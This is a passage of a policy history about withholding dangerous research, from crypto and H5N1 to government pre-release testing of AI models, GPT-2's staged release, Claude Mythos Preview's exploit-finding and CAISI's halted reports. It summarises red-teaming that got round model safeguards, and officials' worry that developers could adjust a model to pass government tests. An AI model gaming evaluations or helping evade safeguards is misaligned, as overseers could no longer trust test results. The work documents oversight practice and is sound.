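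The government increasingly tried to control products instead of papers. It limited exports of strong encryption, and in 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority recover the key. Software companies objected. In *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the NSA acknowledged that an association of software publishers had asked the White House for a faster and more predictable export process. Paper review continued, but it could do little to restrict ciphers that were already on sale.

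Inman later had second thoughts. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available, rather than worried about the damage to intelligence collection.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied whether it could become more transmissible. Each group made a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group sent its paper to *Nature*.

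The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both studies. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government was supposed to restrict federally funded basic research only by classifying it, and it had not classified this work. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board advised the groups to publish their general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In December 2011 the government announced this advice, which it passed on as a request that the authors and journals were free to refuse.

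The authors reluctantly agreed to prepare shortened versions. *Science* said its decision would depend on whether the government produced a written plan for sharing the omitted details with all responsible scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, which they extended to about a year. The pause applied to future experiments and did not settle what to do with the two finished papers.

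### Why partial redaction failed

The board wanted to keep the methods from people who might misuse them but share them with people working on public health. The second group was large. The World Health Organization's flu network alone included more than a hundred national laboratories. Laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating might use the findings to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and other researchers might use them to test vaccines and drugs.

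Nobody had a workable way to share the full papers with only these people. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, keep the list up to date, and stop recipients from passing the papers on. Countries that supplied virus samples could also object if an American list excluded their scientists. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a small group, mostly flu specialists, which concluded that such a system would be too difficult to set up quickly. The group recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay.

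Export law made selective sharing even harder. Gilmore had relied on the exemption for published information, but that exemption might not cover methods cut from a paper before publication. An American university could then need a licence to send those methods to a foreign laboratory, because they would be controlled technical data. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence even to send his revised manuscript to *Science*. He threatened to send it without one, but then applied for a licence, which he received in April 2012.

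The details were not fully secret either. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. Kawaoka argued that people could already find enough information in published work to attempt something similar, so redaction would hinder legitimate researchers more than it protected the public.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. It said the revised papers did not appear to give immediate help to someone wanting to cause harm, and it cited new evidence that the findings could improve surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research, which reassured some members.

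Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had chosen the speakers and agenda to produce the board's reversal. His complaint is a reason to doubt that the board changed its position purely because of the science. But even if the board had still thought the methods dangerous, it would have had no system for sharing them selectively. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

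### Who bore the cost of silence

Most cryptographers who agreed to an NSA request gave up very little. An author might change a passage or lose one publication, and the people who could have used the work to improve security usually never knew what they had missed. The bird flu request would have burdened mainly third parties, especially health officials in countries with outbreaks, and they could object because the dispute was public. The researchers would still have received credit for the main discovery.

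Requests to withhold research were also much easier to get around in cryptography. Anyone with a copy of a paper could post it, and a mathematician abroad could find the same result with little equipment. Few laboratories could safely work with H5N1, so 39 researchers could credibly promise to pause a whole line of experiments. Keeping a finished paper secret was harder. If *Science* and *Nature* had refused to print the methods, the authors could have tried another journal, and anyone with a copy of the manuscript could have posted it, as Gilmore did.

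## Understandings between AI developers and governments, 2019–2025

In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model although no government had asked it to. By 2023 governments were asking developers for early access to their models. That November Britain announced that leading companies had agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the published text of the agreement did not include this promise.

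### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of plausible English. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as misleading news articles and phishing messages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

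OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used each. It had released a version with 124 million parameters in February, and it followed with versions of 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. Meanwhile it shared the larger versions privately with selected researchers.

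By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. But several developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of their text generator, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its model. Unlike the physicists of 1939, OpenAI wanted only a delay, so it could still benefit somewhat even if some groups released their models without waiting.

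In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already public. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. None of this shows whether the delay prevented any harm. Most of the evidence came from people using smaller versions, and OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable.

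Critics called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt from the start. EFF, a digital rights group, warned in February of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, who applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as a recent graduate, argued that withholding it slowed work on detecting fake text more than it slowed replication. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start producing them.

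The announcement brought OpenAI attention, but the company also gave outside researchers the full model and asked them to look for ways to misuse it. It would hardly have needed to do that for publicity alone. By 2026 OpenAI was more worried about models that could attack software than about fake news, and it restricted GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

### What Britain thought it had been promised

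In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to give his government access to new models before release. In June he announced that they would provide "early or priority access", but officials and the companies had not yet agreed on what this meant.

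The government first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, since the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would want them too. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. Officials also worried that the companies could watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The two sides eventually agreed to a compromise in which the companies would keep no logs of the tests and the testers would not type classified information into the models. A tester could instead ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gave expert help with that could probably help with a dangerous one.

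Sunak then invited governments and companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On its second day, 2 November 2023, he announced a "landmark agreement". The official record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a two-page statement by the session's chair, and it differs from what ministers and officials told the public.

| Account | What the companies had agreed |
|---|---|
| Chair's statement, 2 November 2023 | That it was important for governments and developers to collaborate on testing the next generation of models |
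| Sunak's speech, the same day | To work with governments on testing new models before release, and to deepen Britain's "privileged access" |
| Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, 8 November | To work with governments, including national security bodies, on tests for the most extreme risks before releasing their next models |
| Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, 13 December | To allow testing before release, voluntarily |

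Sunak's words come from *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that day that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. Clifford clarified this six days later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), telling MPs that all nine companies invited had signed up, but that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow." In the same committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) from December, Donelan cited the agreement as proof that the companies wanted outside scrutiny.

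When an MP asked Clifford whether developers had agreed to give full access to their models, he answered that the statement showed they had agreed to access for testing extreme risks. But the statement does not mention access. It also does not specify which models governments would test, how long before release, or what a company would have to do if the testers found a problem. Clifford may have been describing what company leaders said in the closed session, or the separate access agreements that Britain was still negotiating with three of the companies. He called those agreements "very complex documents", so officials were putting some terms in writing, but not in the published summit statement.

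The statement also gave American companies a reason to favour American testers. Governments recognised in it that they had a growing role in ensuring outside testing of models "developed within their countries", with help from other governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies were American, and any of these could have gone only to the US government and still claimed to be following the statement. Sunak would have expected them to go to London as well.

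The companies were careful in public. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcoming Britain's new AI Safety Institute. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither man promised to submit a model before release.

### The dispute of 2024

In its May 2024 progress report, the British institute, AISI, said it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies since the Bletchley agreement. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published about half a year after the summit, found that three of the four main developers had not given the access that Britain requested. Observers also disagreed about who had promised what, and when. *Safety first?* traced the promise to commitments that Google, OpenAI,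 Microsoft and Anthropic had made before Bletchley, but TIME's account of the May meeting does not include Microsoft.

Politico had reported the access problem in April 2024. Clark, by then at Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, a senior executive at Meta, said that companies could not satisfy every country separately and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. In these remarks, neither man denied that the companies had agreed to something.

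The parliamentary committee was more critical. According to Wired-Gov, its May report raised concern that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, adds that the MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused such testing, and said that refusing broke the summit agreement. A company could reply that the published statement had not obliged it to hand over anything.

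The companies probably did make some oral commitment, since Sunak and Clifford described one in public within days and no company appears to have contradicted them. But an executive could have meant "we will work with you on testing" as a promise to explore what was practical, while officials heard a promise to deliver each new model before release. Clifford had also told MPs that a company might hesitate because each month of testing would now cost it a month of sales, whereas OpenAI had no serious competitor when it spent about six months testing GPT-4 before release.

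Access had improved by January 2025, when TIME reported that the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three before release (Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Citing security and intellectual property, the institute often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime". Testers who can lose their access have a reason not to embarrass a developer, even if nobody asks them to keep quiet.

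The arrangement was still voluntary in September 2025. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that campaigners thought Google DeepMind was failing to keep its safety commitments, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies. By 2026 the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which had shared models before release, according to CEPA, a think tank. That September, however, the White House reportedly asked two of these companies to make the British testers wait.

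### The American agreements

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced written, voluntary commitments that it had requested from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien explain in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies promised to tell the public more about what their models could and could not do. The companies also promised to share with one another what they learned about how users got around safeguards.

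Under the White House text, the companies promised a public report with each significant new model, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The companies could decide for themselves what was responsible, so a developer that published its test scores and one that withheld them as too dangerous could both claim to have kept the promise. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had also not said how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to make its weights public.

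The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Its announcement described access to major new models before and after release, joint research, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. It did not mention publishing the results.

The institute did publish some of them. Later that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME reports that they found it better than any model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that people could "routinely" get around its safeguards. This report, which was unflattering to Anthropic, came out even though there was no written rule on publication. But the lack of a rule also left officials free to change their minds, and in June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its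 assessments.

Some testing was also moving out of public view. In 2023 Emran Mian, a senior British official, told MPs that the British institute wanted to work openly but could not reveal everything about its national security tests. In October 2024 the administration directed the American institute to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

### Anthropic's nuclear tests

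The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Its three weapons laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes wider cooperation between such laboratories and AI companies, including running OpenAI models on a Los Alamos supercomputer. Anthropic had a more specific arrangement, in which the NNSA tested whether Anthropic's models could help someone with nuclear or radiological weapons.

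Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that its formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had begun in February 2024. The company did not run its own tests of the models' nuclear knowledge and did not publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA gave it only high-level measurements and guidance. The government therefore knew more than Anthropic did about how much nuclear knowledge Anthropic's models had.

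Anthropic published more about the safeguards that came out of this work. In August 2025 it announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and said it was already using the classifier on Claude's traffic. The announcement did not include an assessment of how dangerous the model would have been without the classifier.

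Anthropic had little choice about much of this. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government declassifies it. People call this information "born secret" because the definition applies no matter who produced it. In most other fields, information is classified only if the government owns or controls it and decides to classify it. Nuclear weapons information can be secret as soon as a private person works it out, or perhaps as soon as a model generates it.

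This makes even test results difficult to publish. Suppose a model proposes a weapon design and an expert with a security clearance marks it correct. Publishing the answer with the mark would confirm classified information, and someone who had obtained the same answer could learn from the mark alone that it was right. A percentage score by itself would reveal much less, so the law may not explain every omission. But because it could explain some, a missing nuclear result is poor evidence of an informal request to withhold it.

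The courts have never fully settled how far the law reaches. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb worked, although the writer had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A developer that found something dangerous without the NNSA's help could argue that the First Amendment protected publication, but it would risk prosecution and losing its partnership with the laboratories.

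### The unpublished NIST study

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, also ran tests whose results it could have published. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, held a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 AI researchers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several systems, including one of Meta's open-weight Llama models.

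NIST completed a report but did not publish it. According to The Decoder's summary of WIRED's reporting, people familiar with the matter said the agency wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the new administration's hostility to diversity programmes had played a part. Another theory was that officials had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the political explanation is unconfirmed. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden.

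If NIST was trying to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration, its officials probably made the decision before anyone in that administration could have asked them to. They would then have been restraining themselves based on a guess about what their next superiors would dislike. Representatives of the companies attended the exercise and could presumably fix the flaws in their own products. Other developers did not get the findings, and neither did the organisations using NIST's guidance on AI risks. The exercise was also meant to test that guidance, and participants had reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

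In its July 2025 AI action plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk guidance, but it also called for more red-teaming of the kind NIST had carried out in Arlington.

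## Claude Mythos Preview and the halt to US test reports

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The company described that ability in detail but did not let the public use the model. The British government's testers soon published their own results. In June, White House officials reportedly told the American testers at CAISI to stop publishing theirs.

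### What Anthropic published and withheld

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

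Anthropic also described how it got these results. It put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then worked on different files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final copy checked their reports. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

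Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, saying that no developer, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including its competitors Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said it was in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's cyber abilities, but there appear to be no reports that officials asked it to withhold the model.

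OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 over harms that it expected but had not seen. Anthropic could point to specific flaws in software that people were using, though the announcement also had publicity value. The restriction on general access lasted about two months. Anthropic released a public version with additional guardrails in the second week of June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

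### How Anthropic disclosed the flaws

More than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found still had no fix on the day of the announcement. Carlini and colleagues therefore described many of them without naming the software, and conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Recovering the document from the string is practically impossible, and any change to the document produces a different string. When Anthropic later publishes its report on a flaw, anyone can compute the hash and confirm that the company already had that exact report in April. Breit's 1940 plan to print withheld physics papers with their original dates served a similar purpose, but readers would have had to trust the journals about the dates.

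Readers cannot tell from a hash whether a flaw is serious, or even real, until the document behind it is published. One of the April hashes is for a document about a flaw in an unnamed program that runs virtual machines. Readers had to take it on trust that an attacker inside one virtual machine could use the flaw to write to the host computer's memory, and that Mythos Preview had failed to turn it into a working exploit.

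Before Anthropic publishes the details of a software flaw, its staff or outside security firms reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity and report it to the software's maintainers, who write a fix. Anthropic then waits to publish so that users have time to install the fix, but it publishes no later than 135 days after its report.

The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, gives figures for how far the process had got with open-source software. They cover flaws that the model or a human reviewer rated high or critical.

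| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, with the severity confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic sent on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them directly.

In April, contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had confirmed as high or critical only 62% of the flaws they checked. The two measures differ, but a reader who had applied the April figure to the "thousands" of severe flaws in the announcement would have expected too many. More than a thousand confirmed severe flaws in a few months is still a large number.

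Coordinated disclosure developed when skilled people found flaws one at a time, but Claude Mythos Preview finds them faster than maintainers can fix them. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a severe flaw, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. The 135 days start only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so slower reporting also keeps flaws secret for longer. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

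### Briefings in Congress

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios. A committee aide said the briefings covered the companies' recent models, the consequences for critical infrastructure security, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House.

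The aide called the sessions "proactive engagement", which suggests that the companies attended voluntarily. The public doesn't know what they revealed beyond their published reports. It may have included unfixed flaws in power or water systems, an obvious possibility, but this is a guess. Both companies were also working to get federal agencies access to the models.

### The British results

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published its scores in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

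The second kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. In AISI's simulation of a corporate network, "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In a second simulation, which included industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network.

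AISI's test networks had no defenders watching them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, but did not conclude that it could defeat well-defended ones. AISI published more results in May, and ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of the model finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second simulation in 3 of 10.

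Publishing these scores carried little risk. AISI had built the networks itself, so its results did not expose any real organisation's weaknesses, and Anthropic had already announced that the model was dangerous. The scores gave companies an outside check on Anthropic's claims, and AISI used them to urge organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs.

### What happened at CAISI

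Within about two months, the American testers' leadership changed, an announcement was deleted, and publication of their test reports reportedly stopped. Many of the important details come from unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the post of CAISI director after four days | The Commerce Department acknowledged changing its choice; the White House's role and motive come from unnamed sources |
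| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Public announcement |
| By 11 May | The announcement disappears from the government's website | Reuters checked the page; the White House instruction comes from unnamed sources |
| Early June | National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
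| 20 July | CAISI's next director, Chris Fall, resigns | The Commerce Department confirmed it |

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the department's announcement that it had selected Fall and cites an official who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. By this account, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose someone else. MeriTalk, a trade publication, relays a harsher account from the Washington Post, in which the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had recently declared the company a supply chain risk because it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Nobody has connected the removal with CAISI's publications, but his successors could see that a director might lose the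 job quickly.

The text of the deleted announcement survives in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It describes tests before and after a model's release, sometimes in classified settings, and says that developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. It does not mention publishing the results. Axios and Reuters had reported the agreements before the page was deleted, so deleting it could not have hidden them. Reuters found that the link later redirected to CAISI's own website, and no official has publicly explained why.

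The Wall Street Journal reported the June halt on 9 June, in an article that Hindustan Times also carried. It said that Cairncross and others had told CAISI to stop publishing while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government access to advanced models. The article uses both "asked" and "told" to describe the officials' instruction. A small unit in the Commerce Department has much less room than a newspaper to turn down such a request. CAISI continued its tests and its work with other agencies.

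OpenAI took CAISI's side, although CAISI tests its models. The company had publicly called for the unit to have more resources and responsibilities, and was reportedly telling officials that it was important to preserve the unit's power. The likely alternative was testing by the security agencies, and analysts told the Journal that developers might fear those agencies would judge a model risky and slow its release.

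### How much CAISI had ever published

The deleted announcement said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not yet released. At least four had led to public reports by then. The first was the joint British and American report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, from before the unit took its present name. The other three concerned Chinese models:

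- Three models from DeepSeek, in September 2025. NIST compared them with four American ones on 19 sets of tests.
- Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises the result in its title.

On this count, the public had seen roughly a tenth of the evaluations. The share may be smaller, because the announcement mentioned the 40 "such evaluations" just after describing CAISI's agreements with developers. If the figure covers only tests under those agreements, it excludes the evaluations of Chinese models, and the public had seen almost none of the 40.

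Most of CAISI's findings were therefore already secret before Cairncross intervened, and developers seldom published them either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, and none from CAISI. Confidentiality could explain this, but so could CAISI's smaller budget and staff. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

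### The case for silence and Senator Budd's objections

No official appears to have publicly explained the security reasons for the halt in detail. The Journal linked it to growing concern in the administration about models such as Mythos, which suggests some possible reasons. CAISI tests models with their safeguards removed, and sometimes before anyone outside the developer knows what they can do. A foreign government could learn from a report which American model was most worth stealing or copying, and from a detailed one which methods of attack worked. Classified tests are also less useful if outsiders learn enough to prepare a model for them.

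These reasons justify withholding methods and results for unreleased models better than they justify withholding everything. AISI had published a success rate for Mythos Preview without revealing an exploit, and Anthropic had published far more. An adversary could probably measure for itself most of what a CAISI score would reveal about a model already on sale.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published the letter four days later. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had earned the trust of leading developers. He also stressed CAISI's reports on Chinese models, in which it had compared them with American models and warned businesses about security weaknesses in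 DeepSeek's.

Budd conceded much of the security case. He praised the National Security Agency's expertise and wrote that the government could not ignore the risk of adversaries stealing American technology. He wanted the agency and CAISI to work together. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", but an official could have accepted that wording and still withheld every result for an American model.

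There appears to be no public reply to the letter. The closest thing to an official response predates it. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that the "entire administration is working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but she did not confirm or deny the instruction.

### The White House's growing role

When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce Department official said his appointment had always been temporary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the department expected to name a successor within weeks. By November it had not named one, and the director of NIST was also running CAISI, which the administration had renamed CAISSI.

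On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing, which is somewhat at odds with the Journal's June report that some officials resented him for taking more control.

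AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that officials at the unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP did not name. It cited two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. This may be the arrangement that The Information described or a looser version of it. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions.

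AP also wrote that the unit had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad. By mid-July CAISI had published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. By mid-August it had published, jointly with UK AISI, an evaluation of the cyber abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. For comparison, CAISI included American models it had tested with safeguards switched off.

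Reports on Chinese models thus resumed within about two months, if they ever stopped. As of early November, there is no sign of a new public report on an American model. But the reports published in the nine months before the halt were also about Chinese models, so it is hard to tell whether the June instruction kept any particular report from the public. Reports on Chinese models carry less of the risk that might worry a security official, and they support the administration's claim that American models are ahead. That could explain why they continued, although no official has said so.

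## White House requests and orders to AI developers, June to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and the administration also restricted AI developers directly. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two models and asked OpenAI to restrict access to a third. In August it showed selected companies a framework for testing new models but refused to publish it. By late September it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American testers had finished. Only the order to Anthropic was legally binding, but every developer had seen its effects.

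### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Axios reported that officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and compulsory the order's testing programme should be. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing sources at leading companies, reports that developers were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

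The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model under development was covered
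2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose the partners that would get early access

In the order, the 30 days come before a covered model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before its public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes trusted partners to include critical infrastructure companies. A covered model could therefore go to the government, then to the partners, and only later to the public. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

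The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These seem meant mainly to stop officials from leaking developers' secrets, and the order does not forbid developers from publishing their own test results. It also does not require anyone to publish the government's findings, which agencies can share with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service noted that participating companies might face probing questions about how they built and tested their models, and that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

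The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. But a later section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. One of these was the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

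On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. Since the White House says it does not approve releases, perhaps officials raised no objection and Anthropic took that as approval.

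Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told the administration. Accounts of how the government checked the finding differ. Digital Today reports that the NSA reviewed it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House.

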